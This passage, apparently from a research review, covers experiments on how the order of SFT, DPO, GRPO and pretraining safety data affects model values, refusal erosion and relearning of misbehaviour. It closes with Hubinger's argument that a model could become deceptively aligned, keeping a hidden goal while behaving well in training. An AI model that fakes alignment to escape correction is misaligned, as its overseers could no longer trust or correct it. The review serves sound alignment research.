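To test this explanation, they had a larger model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset marked the supporting answers as preferred, and another marked the opposing ones.

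With this wider gap in values, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, apparently because opposing answers were rare after SFT. SimPO raised support by 15 points. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction. The researchers attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and a smaller penalty allowed larger changes.

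So preference training can change a model's stances if the comparisons are about those stances and the penalty allows a large enough change. But the experiment never puts preference training before SFT, so it can't show that SFT matters because it comes first. SFT might have had just as much influence if it had come last, since it trains the model to copy its examples directly. Bhatia and colleagues mention a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini in which SFT similarly had the most influence on safety behaviour, but that doesn't show whether the order matters either.

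### Five training paths and eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closest to testing the order of stages directly. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Republicans and Democrats, have different majority answers. They built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The models were base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

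Each model went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both methods in either order. The researchers measured the result with an agreement score:

agreement = answers matching group 1 / answers matching either group

If 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer and the trained model agrees with Democrats 90% of the time, training has amplified the imbalance by 20 points.

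All five paths amplified imbalances on reworded versions of questions in the training data. The effect was largest for SFT alone and the two paths ending in DPO, smaller for the two ending in GRPO, and smallest when DPO came before GRPO. On questions outside the training data, the models' preferences moved in the same direction but by less. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the mixture in the data.

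Liu and colleagues conclude that the order of DPO and GRPO matters, but changing the order in their comparison also changed the data each method learned from. Every stage used a balanced mixture except the last, which used the skewed one, so whichever method came last learned from the skewed opinions. The difference could therefore come from how each method handles skewed data, regardless of order.

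Comparing SFT then GRPO with SFT then DPO then GRPO provides a better clue. Both paths end with GRPO on the same skewed data, but the second adds a balanced DPO stage in the middle, and it amplified imbalances less. The researchers suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that it picks the same option in most samples, which leaves GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from. This is a plausible case of one stage limiting what the model can learn in the next, although the second path also had more training in total.

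The basic finding of amplification is fairly robust. It appeared with two more random seeds, with different prompt templates, and when training started from models that already followed instructions. It also remained when the researchers used each model's full probabilities instead of counting only its most likely answer.

### What it takes to remove a preference

The same team then tested whether further training could remove a model's existing preference. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, then ran a final training stage on every mixture for each version.

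A second round of SFT largely erased the starting preference. All 11 versions reached equal agreement with the two parties when the final mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO preserved much more of the starting preference. With DPO, a balanced mixture left each version close to where it had started, and an extreme version needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement. Some versions trained with GRPO couldn't reach equal agreement with any mixture. DPO followed by GRPO preserved the most of the original preference.

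Much of this would happen if each stage trained to full convergence. SFT would overwrite the earlier preference, and DPO on balanced comparisons would keep the reference policy's probability ratio between the two answers.

For example, suppose a model gives the Democratic answer to a question 99 times as often as the Republican one, DPO uses that model as its reference, and β is 0.1. To make the two answers equally likely, the Republican answer needs a reward advantage of:

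0.1 × ln 99 ≈ 0.46

Under the standard assumption about preferences, it then has to win about 61% of the comparisons, or about 67% if the model starts at 999 to 1. So a preference that survives DPO doesn't necessarily mean that training stopped too early or that the model has become resistant to change.

The failures with GRPO are consistent with the sampling problem, since a model with an extreme preference would rarely produce the opposing answer for GRPO to reward. The calculation wouldn't predict these failures, because a perfect optimiser would respond to a large enough reward for that answer.

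The detailed results come from one model and one pair of groups, although Liu and colleagues report similar patterns in the other models. They also report that SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO gave developers the most predictable control over a model's preferences, but were among the paths that amplified imbalances most.

### Harmlessness before helpfulness

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the order of two safety-relevant stages more directly in *OrthAlign*. They trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on 10,000 comparisons about harmlessness and 10,000 about helpfulness, in both orders. They measured harmlessness as the share of harmful requests that got a safe answer, and helpfulness as how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of a comparison model.

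*OrthAlign* also tested the method it is named after, which confines the second stage's changes to directions in the parameters that had little effect on what the first stage taught.

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% | 63.1% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% | 57.9% |
| DPO, harmlessness then helpfulness | 66.5% | 72.3% | 69.4% |
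| DPO, helpfulness then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% | 68.7% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% | 79.6% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% | 77.3% |

Training order still made a substantial difference with OrthAlign, although Lin and colleagues describe the method as robust to order because the averages are similar. Putting harmlessness last made the model 4.6 points more harmless and 9.3 points less helpful, compared with 8.5 and 9.9 points with ordinary DPO. OrthAlign therefore roughly halved the effect of order on harmlessness but barely changed its effect on helpfulness.

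In every case, the model did better on whichever quality it was trained on last. Lu and colleagues found a similar recency effect when safety text helped only at the end of pretraining. Two fully converged DPO stages would have shown no difference between the two orders. The comparison covers one model and doesn't report variation between seeds, so the small differences in the averages mean little. A short final stage on both kinds of data might close the larger gaps.

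Later stages can also reduce the effects of earlier ones. The model scored 90.4% on harmlessness after harmlessness training alone, but 66.5% when helpfulness training followed. After a third stage, for truthfulness, it scored 52.7%, only 6 points above its starting score of 46.7%.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, compares training in sequence with training on both kinds of data at once. The team built the preference comparisons by sampling 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt. Harmlessness was at least 97.5% in all six runs. Helpfulness was 50% for the starting model, 34% to 46% after training in sequence, and 53% to 54% after mixed training. An average of the two scores would favour both recipes over the starting model, even though training in sequence made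 the model less helpful.

This experiment doesn't reverse the sequence, so it can't distinguish the effect of a particular order from the effect of having separate stages. But its results agree with those from mathematics, science and logic, where mixing subjects avoided the worst losses.

The team blames the remaining conflict on the prompts. When a prompt contains only a harmful request, a safe answer has little chance to be useful, and more than 30% of the answers to such prompts received the lowest helpfulness score. Sampling more answers didn't help. The team therefore wrote prompts that combine a harmful request with a harmless one, so that a good answer has to refuse the first and help with the second.

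After three stages, a Llama 3 model trained with these prompts scored 99.7% on harmlessness and 76.6% on helpfulness, compared with 87.3% and 71.6% for OrthAlign. Changing the data improved both qualities, whereas reversing the stages had only raised one and lowered the other. As in *Value Drifts*, part of the training method's apparent limit comes from comparisons in the training data that don't show the model what developers want it to learn.

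### Hysteresis in DPO

If there is a recency effect, the last stage should have the most influence on the model. More worryingly, an early stage might do damage that later training can't undo. Physicists use the word hysteresis for a change that remains after its cause is removed, as when iron stays magnetised after the magnetic field is switched off.

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested for hysteresis in DPO by changing β partway through training. One set of Mistral-7B models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02, then 200 at β = 0.01. Each set used five random seeds.

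The test used short probes to compare the probability a model gives to a correct answer with the probability it gives to a wrong one. A positive score means the model favours the correct answer.

| Probes | β of 0.01 only | β of 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The models that took the detour had worse average scores on all three, even though they trained for twice as long. Pollanen concludes that the first stage caused a loss that the second didn't repair.

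The extra training is also the main problem with the comparison. Models trained at β = 0.01 for all 400 steps might have declined just as much, and without that control the comparison can't show that the higher β caused the decline.

A further difficulty is that Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, whereas in the standard derivation of DPO a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference policy. On that reading, the detour began with the stage that applied weaker pressure.

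The choice of reference matters too. If the second stage took the first stage's model as its reference, the two stages would add up to a single stage with a β of:

1 / (1/0.02 + 1/0.01) ≈ 0.0067

Even a perfect optimiser would then reach a different policy than it would by training only at 0.01, simply because the preferences had more weight. If both stages used the original model as their reference, a perfect optimiser would reach the same policy by either route, so a lasting gap between the resulting policies would be better evidence of path dependence.

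The measurements are also narrow, since the logic score averages three probes and the score for resisting false claims averages two. In Mistral-7B, some settings of β gave a positive logic score with one random seed and a negative score with another. A second statistical test of the logic result gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest that test can give with five pairs of runs. The study gives good reason to test properly for hysteresis in DPO, but it is weak evidence that hysteresis occurs, and it concerns small abilities more than values.

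### Faster realignment after safety behaviour has faded

Training can also leave effects that don't appear in a model's current behaviour. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) tested this with three stages of SFT. The first taught a model to answer harmful requests safely. The second trained it on unsafe answers until its safety score was back near its original level. The third repeated the safety training.

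The models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned safe behaviour faster in the third, although all the models started the third stage with similar safety scores. The researchers call this the rehearsal priming effect. They found the same pattern when they taught models to write positive or negative film reviews and when they trained models on bad advice that made them misbehave more broadly.

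Their theory starts from the share of a model's answers that are aligned, S, and describes how a small update changes it:

change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

The driving force measures how much more the training examples resemble the model's own aligned answers than its unaligned ones. The rebound force comes from the answers the model already tends to give. It opposes the current behaviour and is stronger when those answers are all alike.

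Two models with the same safety score can learn at different speeds. Suppose two models each refuse a harmful request 20% of the time. The first spreads its refusals evenly over ten wordings, while the second, because of earlier safety training, nearly always uses the wording in the training examples. If each answer is a single choice and the harmful answers are varied, the bracket in the formula is about 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the first model and 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 for the second. One more example in that wording therefore raises the second model's refusal rate about ten times as much as the first's.

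The theory also predicts that safety training lasts longer when the safe answers are varied. The researchers tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a wide range of styles. Models trained on the more uniform sets lost their safe behaviour faster, even when the second stage used ordinary, harmless instructions.

This study has better controls than the DPO study. The models started the final stage with similar scores, and each result is an average over three seeds, which varied both the order and the selection of examples. The researchers used base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so earlier safety training was less likely to confound the results. They left Qwen3 out of the safety test because its base model already behaved safely.

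But the first and third stages used the same kind of examples, so a model may have been reproducing familiar answers more than returning to a general tendency to answer safely. Models with a longer first stage also had more training overall. The theory assumes SFT with limited data, and the researchers couldn't directly measure the theory's two forces in models of this size. Huang and colleagues present the experiments as consistent with the theory, and the experiments show little more than that.

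The result still matters for alignment because it also applies to harmful behaviour. A model that had learned to misbehave and then had the misbehaviour trained away could relearn it within a few steps, much as the speech models relearned a lost language faster. A developer who tested only the model's current answers would miss this risk.

### Resistance to new instructions

If training leaves such traces, it might also make some behaviours hard for a later developer or customer to change. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tried to measure this in finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. They first had each model decide, without a policy, whether to allow or remove medical claims and social media posts. Then they gave it a more permissive or a stricter policy and counted how often it changed its decision.

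Under the permissive policies, a written instruction changed between 51% and 80% of the decisions at issue. Under the stricter medical policy, it changed only 10% of these decisions for Llama. In six of eight cases, training the models on examples of the new policy changed fewer decisions than the instruction alone.

These figures probably exaggerate the resistance. When the new policy was stricter, the researchers counted as a conflict every item the model had originally allowed, even though the new policy would still allow many of them. After training on the stricter hate speech policy, Llama changed its decision on 75% of the hateful posts it had previously allowed, 79% of the offensive ones and 5% of those that were neither. The overall rate was only 21% because most of the posts were neither hateful nor offensive. This looks more like following the new policy than resisting it. Three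 of the eight training runs also had only about 500 examples instead of the planned 1,500.

Barreto and colleagues didn't vary the models' training history, so we can't tell from their results where any resistance came from. Liu and colleagues did, using versions of Llama 3.1 that favoured the same party in their final answers but had different preferences after the first stage. They tried to flip these models' answers in several ways. For models that ended up favouring Democrats, the table shows the share of answers that flipped to the Republican position. The first two columns of results come from models with two training stages.

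| Preference after the first stage | Prompt to ignore earlier instructions | Partly undoing the final stage | Further training, after two stages | Further training, after three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% | 41% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% | 28% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% | 83% |

Models that had started with a clear party preference were harder to switch to the other party with a prompt, even if they had originally favored that party. Oddly, the formerly Republican models were the hardest to get Republican answers from, possibly because they needed strongly Democratic data to change sides and so ended up with firmer preferences than the others. The researchers counted any agreement score above 60% as Democratic, so scores within that group could differ widely.

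Partly undoing the final stage brought back Republican answers, which is less surprising because that stage had produced the Democratic ones. The more interesting result came from further training on Republican answers after the three stages. It flipped 83% of answers in models that had earlier given Republican answers, but only 28% in models that had given Democratic answers throughout. Rehearsal priming would predict this difference, although the two groups also differed in their later training data.

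In a final experiment, the researchers matched the models more closely, choosing ones whose agreement scores differed by no more than 0.1 but whose training paths differed. Each model answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, an exam or a set of mathematics problems. The researchers then trained smaller models on those answers, which contained no explicit opinions about the survey questions.

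The smaller models nonetheless moved towards the party, education group or religious group that their teacher favoured. This happened with all five training paths, even when the student came from a different model family. The effect was largest when the teacher was trained with SFT then GRPO, and smallest with SFT then DPO. The teachers had similar scores on the survey questions, so those scores did not predict the difference.

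## When alignment data enters pretraining

Developers can start on alignment before post-training by adding text about good behaviour to pretraining. Three experiments from 2026 seem to favour adding it at different times: partway through, throughout, and at the very end. None of them uses human feedback on a model's own answers at this stage, but they change what a model has learned before it receives feedback. In two of them, every model then goes through the same preference training.

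### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. To make the safety data, they had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to keep the facts but explain the dangers. They also turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and added a warning tag to some harmful text. One model received this data from the start, another after 20% of the tokens and a third after 60%. The second and third models saw only text rated as safe until then. A fourth trained on safe text throughout.

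They then tested how often the models complied with harmful requests under two decoding methods (ways of turning a model's probabilities into an answer). In ordinary sampling, the model picks each token at random from the ten it rates most likely. SafeBeam develops ten possible answers at once and repeatedly drops the half that seem most likely to lead to the warning tag. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

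| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against text optimised to defeat refusals | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam depends on the model linking the tag with harmful content, so it makes sense that more training with the tag usually helped. A simple classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more easily using the internal activity of models that had started safety training early. For ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the tag, Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model benefits from learning general concepts first, because safety lessons that come too soon may remain shallow. But harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour, and after fine-tuning on mathematics the 60% start no longer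 did best, which suggests a limit to how long waiting helps.

An earlier start also means more safety data. It was in the training mix for all 600 billion tokens in one model, for 480 billion in another and for 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter too, because more safety data didn't consistently make a model safer. But there could also be a best amount of safety data, and the model that started 20% of the way through training might have come closest to it. To isolate timing, the models would need to get the same safety examples, each at a different point in training.

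### Reading about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether models behave like the AIs described in their training data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses higher-quality text. For one model, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. For another model, they added documents in which the AI behaves badly.

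The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
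| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is more informative than the fall from 45% to 9% because no synthetic documents covered the questions used to measure it. The model had learned something more general than the right answers to particular scenarios, although the two sets of questions had the same format and similar themes.

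A large difference remained after all the models went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about aligned AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model that had read about misaligned AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

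They also varied when models were trained on text about aligned AIs: throughout pretraining, only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after that. Before post-training, adding the text later had a larger effect. After post-training, the model trained on it throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on it only at the end.

The two-point gap that Tice and colleagues found can't show that placing such text near the end is somewhat less effective, although *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites their work as evidence of this. They trained each version with only one random seed, and the model with the text throughout read about 5.5 billion tokens of it, compared with 0.5 billion for the model that read it near the end. It's more striking that the second model did nearly as well with about a tenth of the text. The tests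 were also simple two-option questions, and the post-training didn't include reinforcement learning.

### Refusal erosion

Lu and colleagues, who varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, measured how much of a model's refusal behaviour later training removes. They call this refusal erosion:

refusal erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after further training

Under DPO, the refusal rate fell from about 89.5% to 57% for the copy that finished pretraining on web text, and from about 88% to 64% for the copy that finished on safety text. Measuring the size of this drop distinguishes a model that resists further training from one that started with a higher refusal rate.

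The gap also appeared when the copies were trained with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both went from almost no correct answers to about 59%, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. On another arithmetic task, both reached about 40%, and refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. The copies learned the rewarded tasks equally well but ended up behaving differently on harmful requests, which had nothing to do with the reward, as one would expect if the objective allows several end points.

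Mathematical text and a second kind of web text gave no protection, while synthetic educational text helped on some tests. Text about how AI systems ought to behave gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the safety copy wasn't just repeating refusal phrases from its pretraining.

Order also mattered. In the swapped-order comparison, the safety text helped only when it came last, and just 500 million tokens of web text after it removed the benefit.

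The effect almost disappeared in a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, where the safety text was about 0.01% of earlier training instead of 1%. To test whether the small share was the reason, Lu and colleagues went back to the less trained model and used less safety text. Five million tokens, again about 0.01%, had almost no effect, while 50 million had a clear one. If the share determines the effect, a developer would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the main experiment in the larger training run, though nobody has tested this.

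The safety copy also refused more harmless requests that merely sounded risky. A classifier applied to the answers themselves found at most a weak difference in harm between the copies. The safety copy had kept a general readiness to refuse, more than better judgement about what is harmful. The extra refusals of harmless requests did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with a Pythia model. The safety copy's refusal rate again fell less (10.5 points against 25.3), but the two copies each refused about 38% of the risky-sounding harmless requests.

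### Most "early" models also got the text late

Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text has to come last is compatible with a benefit from starting early and continuing, because only they gave a model safety text early and then stopped. Sam and colleagues gave safety data to three models, and all three kept receiving it until pretraining ended. The model trained on text about aligned AIs throughout pretraining was also trained on such text in midtraining.

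The experiments also differ in what they measured, how much text they used and what training followed:

| Experiment | Outcome | Amount of alignment text | Later training | Best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | Going along with harmful requests | More with an earlier start | Following instructions, then mathematics | Depended on decoding and later training |
| Tice and colleagues | Choices in two-option dilemmas | 5.5 billion tokens throughout or 0.5 billion at the end | SFT and DPO, both with safety examples | Little difference |
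| Lu and colleagues | Refusal lost in later training | 0.5 billion tokens in either order | SFT with safety examples, then DPO for helpfulness | Last |

How much text is needed seems to depend on the outcome being measured. In the experiment on aligned AIs, the late text made up about 0.1% of all pretraining, a share at which the protection against refusal erosion was already weakening. But that text described AIs facing dilemmas much like those in the test. Teaching a model which option an AI would choose may take less text than making its refusals last through unrelated training.

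The later stages also differed in their effects. Post-training with safety examples can reinforce what a model learned in pretraining, whereas DPO for helpfulness does little to preserve refusals. A late safety stage could therefore be very useful before DPO for helpfulness but make little difference before post-training with safety examples.

### The same comments, early or late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to isolating the effect of timing. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging each document by a constitution, a written statement of the values an assistant should have. They trained one model with 3 billion parameters on these comments throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another on the same comments only in the final stage. Both models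 then went through identical SFT.

The model that had the comments throughout followed the constitution better. In moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, it chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late model. It gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice, while the late model and models trained without the comments favoured learning and creativity. But the late model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

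This is the best evidence that the right time to add alignment data depends on what developers want to improve, because both results come from the same pair of models. It still has two weaknesses. The late comments arrived while the learning rate was falling, so each may have changed the model less than an earlier one would have. The researchers also measured values by the probabilities the models gave to listed options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when answering freely.

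The early advantage in the dilemmas was only about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, so it grew with longer pretraining, whereas the protection against refusal erosion shrank. The two findings are compatible if the share of alignment text matters, because the comments covered part of the corpus, while the safety text in the other experiment stayed at 500 million tokens.

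The advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when the SFT answers expressed the same persona as the comments. Minder and colleagues also tested removing every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. On average, the model with early comments still cited that article 21% as often as it did after full SFT, while a model without the comments never cited it. Pretraining on the comments therefore affected the model's behaviour as an assistant even where SFT included no examples of that behaviour.

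The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models became less aligned. Those with early comments kept their lead on values but had no clear advantage in keeping their refusals. On one jailbreak test, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2% for every model, protecting refusals far better than the early comments did.

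### Early exposure to fine-tuning data

Other researchers have studied the same question for knowledge and skills. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, trained them on a specialised subject such as music, then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. For some models, they also mixed part of the specialised data into pretraining.

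When every model trained on the music data until it stopped improving, early exposure made almost no difference to how well the models learned it. But after the chemistry training, the models with early exposure had forgotten less of the music data. As with refusal erosion, a test given straight after the music training would not have shown this difference.

Those models had also seen more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with exactly one pass through the data. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the immediate result worse but reduced later forgetting. They conclude that developers should divide scarce data between the two stages.

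Their explanation uses a simplified network in which a feature's strength is the product of two weights, as in the earlier example of cows and grass. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so if pretraining leaves both at zero, neither can grow later. The network then has to learn about music by altering features it also uses for other subjects, and the chemistry training overwrites them. Even a little music in pretraining can start a specialised feature growing, and the chemistry training then doesn't change that feature.

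The network without early exposure can still learn the new material, so this differs from a loss of plasticity. Few weights in a real network are exactly zero, so late training would probably slow the development of specialised features rather than prevent it. The experiments used only supervised training, so they do not show whether early exposure protects against forgetting during RLHF.

Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, found a similar benefit with models of 1 billion parameters. They compared ordinary pretraining with pretraining in which up to 5% of the tokens came from a dataset about music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on that dataset until performance stopped improving. Early exposure lowered the final test loss by 0.8% to 2.0% and reduced forgetting of general knowledge. On proofs, the model with early exposure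 outperformed one three times its size that was trained on the subject only during fine-tuning. Replaying general text during fine-tuning helped but didn't eliminate the difference.

The best time to add the data depended on how much of it there was. With 300 million tokens of music, adding it from the start worked well. With only 30 million, it was better to add it during the last 20 billion tokens of a 200-billion-token run. Baek and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a small dataset mixed in from the start repeats many times. Repetition may not be the whole explanation, though. The small dataset repeats about seven times whether it makes up 1% of the last 20 billion tokens or 0.1% of the full run, and they tried both. The late mix did better than any of the early ones.

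### Reverting to pretraining behaviour

If alignment training wears off, a model may be returning to what it learned in pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity and compare it to a stretched spring.

The researchers first tested whether it is easier to return a model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning than to move it to a later one. They divided a set of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples into three parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each. Then they trained later copies on answers from earlier copies, and the reverse. Going backwards always gave a lower training loss. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the loss was 0.159 when the second copy trained on the first copy's answers and 0.202 when the first trained on the second's. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. A lower loss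 could also mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

A second experiment trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, followed by up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but became less safe than the others once the unsafe training began. Safety initially dropped faster in larger models and in more heavily pretrained versions of one model.

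This is good evidence that a small amount of opposing data can undo alignment training. It is weaker evidence of a return to pretraining behaviour, because the unsafe answers pushed the models in that direction. If the models had only been returning to a shared starting point, extra safe training should have slowed the decline in safety or made no difference, but it left them worse off. Longer training on safe answers may have made those answers more alike, which would fit the finding by Huang, Chen and Dong that safety training wears off faster when the safe answers are uniform.

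Ji and colleagues also offer a theory in which further training disturbs each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to its size:

change in fit to a dataset ∝ 1 / size of the dataset

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, a small new dataset disturbs what the model learned from the alignment data 1,000 times as much as what it learned from pretraining. But the derivation treats the model as fitting all its data together, so the order of training makes no difference. On this theory, alignment text in pretraining should help because there is more of it, regardless of when it is used in training. The experiments that kept the text the same and changed its timing suggest that the amount of text can't be the full explanation.

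### How little it takes to override midtraining

Pretraining text can have a large effect on later behaviour, yet that effect can be easy to override. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed both in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. In their invented task, a model must choose a ship for a trading run. One version of the largest model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit.

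Both versions then went through the same fine-tuning on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same ship. When the two conflicted in later tests, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit version chose the most profitable ship 92% of the time. Because the fine-tuning examples fitted either motive, the earlier text determined which one the model used.

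Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The charter version now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values wouldn't have noticed the change. Larger amounts of midtraining text, up to a billion tokens, didn't remove this weakness.

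Early text had less influence on situations that fine-tuning left out. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the midtraining text described those two rules without demonstrating them.

The effect also depended on the training method. In a different model, charter text raised the rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after GRPO without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing first, it often considered the charter's ideas, sometimes quoting its wording, and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

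These results help explain why the effect of the text about aligned AIs lasted through post-training. Less than a tenth of the SFT and DPO data in that experiment was safety examples, and those focused on misuse, such as toxic content, rather than on power-seeking or deception. Earlier training could therefore still influence whether the model sought power or deceived. A long stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded deception, even occasionally, would be a much harder test of whether the effect lasts.

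### From training text to human feedback

Unlike human feedback, documents stay the same whatever the model does, so a model can learn good behaviour from them without having to produce it first. These experiments therefore can't show whether early human feedback would give a model a lasting goal, or whether it would do so better than text.

The same feedback can have different effects on models with different histories. Lu and colleagues repeated their DPO experiment with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Both copies of the model were trained on the same votes with the same recipe, but the copy that had finished pretraining on safety text again kept more of its refusals of harmful requests.

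In that experiment, people had compared answers from other chatbots. If they had judged the two copies' own answers, the feedback would have differed too, because the copy that refused more often would have given them more refusals to compare. They could have rewarded justified refusals and corrected excessive ones, or made both rarer by consistently preferring answers that comply.

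## Do models keep early goals or move towards what is rewarded?

If a model already has preferences when feedback begins, the feedback could gradually replace them, or the model could keep them and learn to give the rewarded answers anyway. In the second case, the model's final goal would depend on an accident of early training, and later feedback would change only how it behaves during training. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment, meaning that the model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal.

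### Three routes to good behaviour

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) considered how a deceptively aligned model could arise under two assumptions about training. Under high path dependence, repeated runs of the same training can end in very different models, depending on the steps along the way. Under low path dependence, similar training runs all reach much the same simple solution. Experiments on neural networks offer some support for each assumption, and Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

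The argument's premise is that training is so varied and demanding that a model can't score well without fully understanding what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then behave perfectly and get identical scores. One has the intended goal. Another has the goal of doing whatever the developers want, and works out what that is. A third has some unrelated goal and behaves well so that training won't change that goal.

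Under high path dependence, all three begin with a proxy, a rough goal that usually goes along with the intended one. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin would expose the mistake, and more training could correct it. Hubinger describes three ways the model might develop from there:

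1. Training perfects the proxy before the model understands that it is in training. Deception would then bring no extra reward, so the model keeps the right goal.
2. The model comes to understand its training first, including what the developers want. Training then replaces the proxy with a pointer to that understanding.
3. The model comes to understand its training first, and training turns the proxy into a long-term goal. A model that wants coins for ever can reason that it should do as the developers wish now and collect coins later.

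Hubinger thinks the first route is unlikely because, once the proxy is fairly good, learning more about the world raises the score faster than perfecting the proxy. The model then has more information about what developers want than its goal reflects, and training can raise the score by making the model use that information.

The second and third routes both do this, but Hubinger expects the third to be easier. The second needs a pointer that picks out exactly the right thing. A duckling that follows the first creature it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if the first creature it sees is a person. Each such error lowers the model's reward and takes more training to fix. A deceptive model doesn't have this problem, because it has a reason to act on anything it learns about the developers' wishes.

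Under high path dependence, the outcome depends on whether the model acquires the right goal before it understands its training. That understanding is harmless if the model already has the right goal, but it can protect a wrong goal if it comes too soon.

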